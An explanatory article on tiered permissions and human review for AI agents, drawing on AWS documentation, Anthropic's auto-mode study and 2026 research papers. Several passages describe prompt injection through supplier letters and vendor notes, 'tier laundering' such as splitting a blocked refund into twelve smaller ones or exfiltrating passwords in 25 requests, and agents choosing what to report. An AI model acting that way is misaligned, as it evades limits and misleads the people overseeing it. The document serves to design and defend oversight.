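# Tiered permissions for AI agents and the human review of what they report

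## What the act, inform and escalate tiers are

Tiered permissions are rules that sort an AI agent's actions by how much human involvement each one requires. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. In a typical three-tier scheme, the agent takes some actions without telling anyone (act), takes others and reports them afterwards (inform), and holds the rest until a person approves them (escalate).

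In a company's accounts office, such an agent might file each emailed invoice under the right supplier and month without reporting it to anyone. When a customer writes that a $30 refund never arrived, the agent checks the payment record, reissues the refund and adds a line to a report for the accounts manager. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent drafts the new bank details and waits for the manager's approval. A misfiled invoice is a nuisance, but a false change of bank details can send every later payment to a thief.

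Filing invoices is in the act tier, which covers whatever the agent may do without telling anyone. The refund is in the inform tier, where the agent needs no permission but must report the action to a person afterwards. The bank details are in the escalate tier, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before acting. The log, the stored record of what the agent did, may include actions from all three tiers, whether or not anyone reads it.

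A person approves an action before the agent takes it and reviews it afterwards, so approval can prevent a mistake, while review can find one, sometimes repair it, and change the rules for next time. The two also differ when the person does nothing. If the manager ignores the request about the supplier, the old bank details stay in place, but if the manager ignores the report about the refund, the money has still been paid out.

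### Recording, notifying, reading and reversing

A company that claims human oversight of its agent's refunds could mean that it records them, notifies a manager, has the manager read the reports, or can reverse the refunds. Suppose the agent reissues a $30 refund on Tuesday morning. The payment software records the amount, the customer and the time in a log. At five o'clock the system notifies the manager by mailing the day's report. On Thursday the manager reads the report in the sense that matters for review, comparing the refund with the bank statement, and discovers that the first refund had arrived after all, so the company has paid twice. The manager then asks the card processor to reverse the second payment, which works only if the processor still allows it and the manager has the authority to ask. By then the review lag (the time between the action and a person's examination of it)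 is already two days.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. A log can grow for years without anyone reporting on it. A mail filter can move a report to a folder the manager never opens. A junior clerk may read every line carefully but have no power to cancel anything. People can also skip steps, as when an auditor reads the log although no notice was sent. Some reading is also more thorough than other reading. A manager who glances at "14 refunds, $412" can see that the total is plausible but has not examined any individual refund.

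Two cases from outside office work, both discussed in the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 2020 paper *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, show how much depends on the last step. High-frequency trading algorithms have set off crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. The logs are useful because the managers have the power to act on them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, pilots were poorly placed to step in when the MCAS flight-control software, which depended on a single sensor, went wrong. The manual did not describe the software, and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override.

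### Variants of the three tiers

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends tiers of this kind to customers who build agents. It calls them autonomous, notify and approve in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible. Notify actions carry moderate risk, and the agent goes ahead with them "with operator awareness". Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and need a person's explicit consent. AWS advises customers to encode the tiers as policies in a gateway, software that checks each action before the agent can execute it, so that the tiers don't depend on the agent following written instructions.

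Nearly all of the AWS guidance on human oversight concerns the approve tier. A request to a reviewer should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. Software first filters out clear policy violations so that reviewers see the ambiguous cases. If a reviewer does not answer in time, the request moves to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Customers should also monitor the length of the approval queue and log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time.

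Notify actions get no comparable treatment. None of the five implementation steps assigns someone to read the notices, sets a deadline for reading them or counts those left unopened. The software can deliver a notice, but it can't ensure "operator awareness". The audit trail would not show that a notice was ignored either, because it records decisions, and an operator who ignores a notice hasn't made one. A customer could follow all the guidance and have a complete record of approvals even if no one had ever read a notice.

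Another variant puts a short cancellation window between the report and the point at which the action becomes final. The office agent tells the manager that it is about to reissue the refund, waits fifteen minutes, and pays unless the manager cancels. As with approval, a person can stop the action before it takes effect, but here the action goes ahead if nobody responds. If the manager is out at lunch, a change of bank details that needs approval is blocked, while the refund goes through. The window therefore helps only if someone is watching during those fifteen minutes. For a manager who reads reports in the evening, it works like the inform tier, except that refunds are slower. The window is more useful when the action can't be undone, as with an email to a customer, but someone still has to be watching. An escalate tier can also become a cancellation window by accident if whoever sets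 the timeout lets unanswered requests go ahead.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort the user's role where AWS sorts the agent's actions. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make separately from capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Their scale has five roles, in order of rising autonomy for the agent:

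- The operator plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any moment.
- The consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes. This user can pause the agent and request changes to earlier work, but may have no way to edit it directly.
- The approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password, a failure it cannot get past or a consequential action that needs a signature.
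- The observer can follow the activity log but can give no input. The only control is an emergency off-switch that stops everything.

Feng and colleagues keep the agent, its tools and the request the same across the five roles. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An approver supplies logins along the way and confirms the report's format, while an observer receives a finished report.

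The roles match the tiers only loosely. In one afternoon with one agent, the accounts manager is an approver for the bank details and close to an observer for the invoices, but no role quite fits the refunds. An observer can see a wrong refund in the log but can only switch off the whole agent, which does not bring the money back. A consultant can have earlier work changed, but only while the agent keeps returning for advice. The inform tier needs a person who stays out of the way like an observer but can still get a particular action undone.

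For Feng and colleagues, a "user" may be another AI agent, so the approver is not always human. They leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by human approvers and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also point out that if an agent can generate revenue on its own once a user gives a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. That argument applies at least as well to the inform tier, where the agent does not have to wait for approval.

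### Levels of automation

The idea of a machine that acts first and reports afterwards is decades older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale from full human control to full automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not, and its inventors never intended it as guidance for system design.

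Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a version in 2000, and Shneiderman reprints its wording. At levels 1 to 4, the human chooses and acts. The computer offers no help at level 1, a complete set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. From level 5 up, the computer carries out the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the human learns about it and when.

| Level | What the computer does (2000 wording) | Nearest equivalent in a tiered scheme |
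|---|---|---|
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Escalate tier |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Cancellation window |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Inform tier |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | Act tier with a log that people can consult |
| 9 | "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to" | Inform tier in which the agent chooses what to report |
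| 10 | "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | Act tier with no reporting at all |

Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in who controls what the human is told. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if the human thinks to ask, and at level 9 it decides what to report. An inform tier belongs at level 7 but can slip to level 9 without anyone intending it. If the agent's instructions tell it to report any unusual refund, the agent judges what is unusual, and a manager who sees no reports cannot tell whether there were no unusual refunds or the agent left them out. The scheme stays at level 7 if the payment software adds every refund to the report, whatever the agent writes.

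Even level 7, at which the computer "necessarily informs" the human, requires only that the computer send a notice. No level requires the human to read it, because the levels describe what the machine does.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. The three tiers mostly govern the last stage, which helps explain why an escalated action can still save a person a good deal of work. Without asking, the office agent reads the supplier's letter, compares it with past correspondence and drafts the new record. It stops only before execution.

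Shneiderman calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" because a single line implies that every gain in automation must reduce human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes so that a design can score high on both. (Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.) The objection is fair, and the inform tier illustrates it. The arrangement is high on automation and reasonably high on control if the manager reads the refund reports and can recover a wrong payment, but the same software with the same settings is high only on automation if the reports go unread.

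### Why report instead of asking

One reason for an inform tier is that waiting for approval delays routine work. Suppose the agent reissues forty refunds a day and the manager takes an average of two hours to answer a request. If each refund needs prior approval, forty customers wait about two hours longer for their money and the manager is interrupted forty times. AWS gives the same reason for having tiers at all, arguing that if every action gets the same scrutiny, either routine work slows "to a crawl" or a serious decision goes through without a proper check. If the agent pays first and reports afterwards, customers get their refunds at once and the manager can review all forty in one sitting. The review may also be more accurate, since three refunds to the same address stand out in a list but are easy to miss when the requests arrive hours apart.

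In exchange, the company loses the chance to stop mistakes before they happen. A wrong refund has left the account before anyone sees it, so the company then has to recover the money and correct the rule. This is a sensible trade-off for small, recoverable sums, provided that someone reviews the agent's reports later. If the agent sends reports but nobody reviews them, it has the same freedom in the inform tier as in the act tier.

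Removing approvals does not remove the work of oversight. According to Shneiderman, critics of autonomous systems commonly observe that people spend more effort monitoring a computer when they are unsure what it will do. In the inform tier, that effort moves to reading reports, which nobody is waiting on because the customer already has the refund and the agent has started its next task. People whose work has stalled soon contact a manager who is behind on approvals, but a manager may fall behind on reports for months without hearing from anyone. The permission rules look the same whether or not anyone reads the reports, so the company can learn how many are read, and how soon, only by measuring it.

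## Sorting actions into tiers

Sorting begins with a list of everything the agent can do, including actions nobody plans to request. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, observes that developers often connect an agent to whatever tools they have already integrated, so which actions need approval depends on technical convenience. In the accounts office, the connection that lets the agent reissue a refund may also let it create a new refund for any amount or edit a customer's card details. If the office has no use for those actions, it can disconnect them instead of assigning them to tiers.

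Each remaining action needs to be judged on four points: how much harm one error does, whether the company can undo it, who else it affects, and how soon the error would show without any review. For the office agent, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Harm from one error | Can the company undo it? | Who else it affects | When an error would show without review | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
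| File an emailed invoice | A few minutes of searching | Yes | Nobody outside the office | When someone next needs the invoice | Act |
| Reissue a $30 refund | $30 | Usually, for a while | One customer, who gains | Perhaps never | Inform |
| Email a payment reminder | An annoyed customer | No | One customer | Within days, by complaint | Inform, with a cancellation window |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every payment until someone notices | The record, but often not the payments | The supplier | When the supplier asks for its money | Escalate |

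One reason to keep refunds out of the act tier, even at $30 each, is that the person best placed to notice an error also profits from it. A customer who gets the same refund twice has little reason to call, so the error can repeat for as long as nobody reads the agent's reports. By contrast, a customer who gets a reminder for a bill already paid will probably complain.

People can disagree about what counts as "harm" or "undo", so Bahidika suggests criteria a company can look up. Stakes depend on the money at risk, the number of third parties affected and the regulatory exposure. Reversibility depends on whether an automated rollback exists, how long the action can be reversed and whether outsiders can see it. Companies may calibrate these criteria as they like if they document their choices for an auditor. Stakes and reversibility can conflict. A large order may be easy to cancel, while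 a trivial public post under someone's name may be impossible to take back. The amount of money also matters. Bahidika's illustrative defaults require approval for refunds, but the paper treats a mistaken refund by a shop's agent as a modest and reversible harm if the agent can refund only small sums.

Approval does not make an action reversible. Safin and Balta (2026) stress in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that requiring approval is a decision about oversight, while reversibility depends on the tool and on how difficult or expensive a rollback is in practice. For example, a payment is as hard to recover when a manager approved it as when the agent made it alone.

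Even so, people can disagree about whether the same action is reversible. Bahidika calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and they class this as reversible, partly because whoever receives a misdirected document can correct the mistake. The difference depends on the recipient, since a colleague can forward a misdirected invoice to the right department, but the office can't undo the disclosure if a stranger reads a customer's bank statement.

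An office can sometimes change the action instead of arguing about its tier. Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it final. The agent can then prepare fifty changes to supplier records without touching the real ones, and the office can discard a bad draft without harm. The method needs a record system that supports drafts, or extra software that adds them but causes some delay.

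### Low stakes at a given volume

A $40 error sounds like low stakes, and it is if the agent makes one a year. Whether an action is low-stakes depends on how often the agent takes it and how long its errors go unnoticed. A rough measure of what a company has at risk is:

*exposure = actions per day × error rate × cost per error × days until review*

In a larger office than the one so far, an agent might report 2,000 actions every working day and get 0.5% of them wrong. At $40 per error, that is ten errors and $400 a day. If someone reviews the reports at the end of each five-day week, $2,000 of errors will have built up by then. If nobody ever reviews them, the errors will cost $100,000 over a 250-day working year. An office where the agent takes the same action 20 times a day, with the same error rate, would lose $1,000 in that year.

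The formula assumes that errors continue at a steady rate until a reviewer finds them, and that the reviewer then recovers the money or fixes the cause. If complaints or the bank reconciliation expose some errors earlier, the true figure is lower. If the reviewer only notes each week's errors, the office still loses $2,000 a week and reaches the same $100,000 after fifty weeks.

The assumption that the error rate stays steady is less likely to hold. Suppose a software update makes the agent misread one supplier's invoices, and the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 20%. The week's exposure is then $80,000, and the office learns of the jump only when someone checks. Each error can also cost more the longer it goes uncorrected, because a card processor may refuse to reverse a payment after some weeks.

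The formula also cannot replace judgement about the harm from a single error. If the agent changes bank details twice a day, is wrong 0.5% of the time and costs the company $20,000 with each mistake, the expected loss over a five-day week is $1,000. That is half the figure for the reported actions above, yet few managers would accept a small chance of losing $20,000 at once for the sake of convenience. The escalate tier suits such rare, heavy losses, and the formula is most useful for small, frequent losses that look harmless individually.

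### Capability and permission

A better model lowers the error rate, which is one of the four terms. It doesn't change how much harm an error does, and it may increase the number of actions because people give it more to do. So an office that moves an action to a freer tier whenever a stronger model comes out considers only part of the exposure.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil propose assessing what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a signature for it. One five-level scale describes capability, from returning results when someone calls the agent to running an operation by itself. The other describes permission, from tools that a person invokes for each task to agents that act on their own within set policies.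 Reviewers first find the capability level, which sets an upper limit on the permission level. They then choose a permission level by asking whether the risk is acceptable, given how reversible the actions are and who answers for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use, each given one level less autonomy than it could technically support. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole repair workflows by itself, but a bad repair can corrupt the data systems that depend on it, so a person supervises and approves the consequential steps. The system is allowed to act under supervision because people can check the results against the true data and reverse the repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It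 is only allowed to advise, because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

These cases illustrate the reasoning but don't measure its effect, because Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of errors or accidents at different levels. The scale also rates whole systems, and its middle level includes both actions that need approval and reversible actions that don't, so a company that chooses that level still has to sort the individual actions.

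### Enforcing the tiers outside the model

An office can apply a tier by instructing the model, for example, to "ask the manager before any refund over $50". Or it can set the gateway software to hold every such refund until the manager approves it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for the gateway on security grounds. A language model only produces output, which other software turns into a payment or an email. A check at that point doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it still works if the model has misread a request or followed a prompt injection, which is a command that an attacker hides in a document or message. If a supplier's letter contains the line "your manager has already approved this change", the model may accept it, but the gateway will find no approval on record. AWS advises customers to treat the model as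 an untrusted actor. Its gateway blocks every call unless a rule allows it, and the list of tools given to the model omits any that the agent could never use.

Experiments support the distrust of written instructions. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to draw it into breaking a company policy. When the model had not seen the policy, at least one forbidden call went through in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in its instructions, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%, but the model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The agent would presumably break fewer rules in ordinary office work, which contains fewer such traps, though a letter from a fraudster is one.

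How instructions are phrased also affects how often agents follow them. *AGENTS.md* is a file of written instructions that developers leave for coding agents, and *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports how often agents obeyed policies written in different styles. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, running the model claude-opus-5, complied with 78.0% of direct instructions, 77.2% of those that came with a reason, and 64.2% of conditional ones. The lower rate is a problem for anyone who writes tiers into a prompt, because tier rules are nearly always conditional, such as "if the refund is over $50, ask."

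The choice of model makes an even larger difference. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), overall compliance with a stated regulation ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Adding a low penalty to a firmly worded rule cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, but compliance returned to 100% when enforcement was high. An office that tuned its wording for one model would have to test it again after every upgrade.

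*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends hard mechanisms wherever someone can define the rule concretely. A hard mechanism can enforce "no refund over $50 without approval", but "be tactful in reminders" is too vague and has to be left to the model or to a second model that checks the first. A guard model that Shang and colleagues trained for this purpose still let forbidden calls through in about 8% of the hostile episodes.

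A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, the refund limit in the payment connection does not apply there.

### Classifying by tool, arguments and context

The crudest rules assign every use of a tool to the same tier. For example, all invoice filing is in the act tier, and all bank changes are in the escalate tier. These rules are easy to write and audit, and they work when every use of a tool carries about the same risk, but they fail for tools with many uses. Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test used a permitted tool by design, so a list of forbidden tools would have stopped none of them.

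A finer rule checks the arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls a tool. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds under $500. Another AWS example permits bulk discounts only for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. An office should check where the information used by its own rules comes from. A limit on the refund amount is sound because the software pays the amount in the call, but a rule that allows refunds marked "duplicate charge" is weak because the agent writes that mark.

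Arguments written as free text are harder for a rule to check. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code that patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments are fragile. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same push if an option comes between the two words. The documentation says that such a rule covers the usual form of a command but is not a security boundary around the program. A rule can check arguments more reliably when they are in separate fields, such as amount, recipient and currency.

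Some actions can't be sorted into tiers by their arguments alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email, which may be harmless when its text depends on a public document and harmful when it depends on both a confidential file and a document from an untrusted source. The paper's software records which messages and results may have influenced each action, and follows those links backwards. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it carries sensitive data and untrusted material has influenced it. The software guarantees only that the rules are applied to what it has recorded, so it lets through any unsafe action that the policy permits.

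Context can also move an action between tiers during a task. The software company Databricks describes a risk score that rises as an agent handles sensitive material. Once the score passes a threshold, the agent needs a person's approval to send email it could previously send freely. Context also includes the order of steps. In tests of seven models, *AgentLTL* (2026) found that every model complied least with the required overall sequence of actions, and did much better on the choice between branches of a procedure, the arguments and the number of calls. For example, an agent may make the correct payment to the correct account before doing the check that should come first.

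The accounts office can mix these methods. Filing invoices needs only a rule based on the tool, refunds need a limit on the amount, and an email with an attachment may need a rule about where the attachment came from.

### Who may change a tier

An agent that could edit its own tiers could give itself any permission, so Bahidika lists changes to the agent's oversight settings among the actions the agent must never take alone. Changes made by people need control too, and Bahidika recommends logging every change to the tiers and, in sensitive settings, having someone else in the company review it.

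Rules in a gateway make this division of labour practical. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules without modifying the agent's code. The developer who wants the agent to finish more work then doesn't have to be the person who decides what it may do without asking. Claude Code similarly lets users save permissions when they approve a command, and these tend to widen with use, but an IT department can deploy managed settings that users can't override. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a user's saved permission can't cancel the company's prohibition.

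Even an authorised change can do the opposite of what its author intended. In one AWS example, a rule denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the denial to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but it lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked. AWS offers software that compares the two versions mathematically and labels the new one "more permissive". A reviewer who sees that label knows to ask whether anyone meant to loosen the rule.

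### Small actions that add up

Actions that are each in the right tier can together produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. Suppose the office lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 and report them afterwards. A customer demands $600, the gateway blocks the refund, and the agent issues twelve refunds of $50 instead. The agent may have found that smaller amounts go through, without intending to evade the limit.

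Bahidika calls this tier laundering, in which a series of low-tier actions produces an outcome that belongs in a higher tier. In the paper's example, an agent steals data by reading a file of passwords once and then sending its contents out in 25 small web requests, none of which triggers a check. Standard policy engines miss such sequences because they decide each request independently, as Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. These engines cannot forbid an outside message on the grounds that the agent read something confidential an hour ago.

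People who approve actions one at a time can also miss violations that depend on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing the file's history. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

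To test how much the history helps, they asked 80 volunteers to make twelve approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. A fourth display combined the facts in the log into a single statement of what the action would do, and volunteers who saw it still approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two displays is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a drop of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, rather than from combining it into one statement.

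Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks which files an agent built from which sources. The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Bahidika proposes a simpler remedy, in which software keeps running counts of the agent's recent changes, outside contacts and sensitive reads. It raises the tier of the next action when a count passes a threshold or the sequence matches a known pattern. Bahidika did not test this detector. The paper's pilot on 177 incidents concerned the sorting of past failures into tiers and did not measure how common laundering is or how well software can catch it.

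Bahidika's pilot drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with 1,449 entries in April 2026. It used only the incidents whose official classification gave both a level of autonomy and a level of harm. A rubric combined the two levels to assign each incident to one of four tiers. There were 121 incidents in the lowest tier, where the agent acts and software logs the action, 9 in the notify tier, 6 in the approve tier and 41 in the top tier, where the agent may not act alone.

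The 41 are all the incidents that caused tangible harm, because the rubric assigns every such incident to the top tier. An office that sorts actions in advance doesn't know which ones will cause harm. The rubric also uses autonomy where the framework uses reversibility, so the pilot doesn't test half of the sorting method. Bahidika argues that the top tier would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 cases, those with medium or high autonomy. The rubric puts the other 15 in the top tier, but this part of the analysis puts them in the notify tier, and the paper doesn't explain the inconsistency. Bahidika acknowledges that the estimate assumes perfect enforcement and that one person did the analysis, without testing it on a separate set of incidents.

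The result on consistency is more solid. When Bahidika derived tiers from three annotators' separate readings, agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who classify the same incident will therefore often, but not always, reach the same tier, so two managers who sort the same agent's actions should probably compare their lists.

### Caps on totals and rates

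The twelve $50 refunds would have stopped early if the office had also limited the total refunded to each customer. Until recently, a gateway could not easily enforce such a limit. Cedar, the language AWS uses for its rules, "looks at one request at a time" (InfoQ, 2026), but many of the limits companies want apply to a sequence of actions. AWS now has a second language, Dogwood, for rules that take earlier actions into account.

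AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* works through two such caps. The first limits value. The gateway denies a transfer if it would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more, so the third transfer of 1,000 in that period is denied. The second limits rate, denying the fourth transfer in any five minutes regardless of the amounts. Both count a transfer when the agent requests it. If they counted only completed transfers, several simultaneous requests could each pass a check against the same old total and together exceed the cap.

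Unlike the exposure formula, a value cap also sets a maximum loss that holds even if the estimated error rate is wrong. In the smaller office from earlier, the agent reissues forty refunds a day of about $30 each, or $1,200 in total. With a cap of $1,500 a day and a review every five working days, the office can lose at most $7,500 between reviews, even if every refund is a mistake.

The office also has to choose what happens when the agent reaches the cap. The AWS examples deny the action. Bahidika prefers an action budget, under which the agent pauses until a person authorises more. Budgets can cover money, time, tool calls or changes to records. For refunds, a pause is better for customers than a denial, but if the cap is below the traffic on a normal busy day, the manager will get a stream of requests. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records what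 a rule would have blocked without blocking it. Using this mode for a few weeks would show the office where to set the cap.

The caps also have loopholes. AWS counts only within a session, which is a group of requests that share an identifier supplied by the caller. An agent or program can reset the count by starting a new session, which is why AWS warns against relying on its rate limit to stop a determined caller. Adding or updating one of these rules also ends current sessions and clears their totals. No rule can cover more than 24 hours, so the rules can't enforce a monthly limit on refunds to one customer. An office that needs such a limit should keep the running total in the payment system, where it carries over between sessions and includes refunds that staff issue by hand.

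Caps on money and frequency don't catch the auditor's file, because it was a single email with no monetary value. To catch it, the office needs a rule about where the data came from, or a person who can see the file's history before approving it.

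## How many actions to hold for approval

A person who approves an agent's actions needs time to judge each one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a short prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide, while those who saw the user's instructions and a full log took 38.6 seconds. The log was worth the extra time because it helped volunteers refuse many more bad requests. But the agent in the larger office reports 2,000 actions a day, and a manager who spent 38.6 seconds on each would need more than 21 hours.

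If the office holds too many actions, the manager may keep answering requests but stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* likewise warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals". The manager may instead change the settings so that the requests stop, which moves the actions to a freer tier although nobody has judged them safe. Either way, changes to bank details get less scrutiny along with refunds, because requests for both arrive in the same queue.

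### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of how well people read these requests comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the actions and blocks those it judges dangerous.

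Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

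The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked, and refused only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

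A fall of this size could cost an office more than the extra approvals save. At the expected $1,000 a week worked out earlier, the agent's wrong bank changes cost the company $50,000 over a 250-day year. If the manager catches 17% of the mistakes, approval saves $8,500 a year. If the office then puts fifty $30 refunds a day into the queue ahead of the bank changes, and the manager's catch rate falls to 5%, approval of the bank changes saves only $2,500, or $6,000 less. At the same 0.5% error rate, the year's wrong refunds total $1,875, so even catching all of them would not make up the loss. The catch rates come from an experiment with coders and may not fit an accounts manager, but the trade-off is the same at other rates.

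Fatigue can't explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on. A shorter queue might raise the share that a tired reviewer catches from 5% to 17%, which is still a poor safeguard. The other misses must be due to what the prompts showed or to the testers' situation.

The test was unusual because the code was not the testers' own, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read each command. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous ones as they did. The company was also evaluating its own product while making it the default. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude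 Code*, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that the check had missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

Developers who work on their own projects describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, at 70%, than among the others, at 43%. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported the habit more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. We can't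 calculate a catch rate from these answers, and some of the requests were surely harmless. But the survey makes it harder to attribute the testers' result to indifference to someone else's code.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They read plain descriptions such as "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" instead of commands, and they had only 18 decisions to make. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were unrequested. Such actions are much rarer in real work, where Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk.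 Yan's figure is therefore probably too optimistic for an office, and Anthropic's may be too pessimistic.

### Approved prompts and bypassed prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The company's earlier article put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful.

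How users avoid the prompts is better evidence that the escalate tier is too long. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Some allow any command, and far more allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly everything because the agent can write any program in Python. About 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some time or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

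Each of these settings moves actions from the escalate tier to the act tier. The user may only want to finish the afternoon's work, but the permission can remain long after that. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has approved the same request ten times may just be tired of being asked. The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

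*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside. The analysis covers only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often people switch off the prompts without harm.

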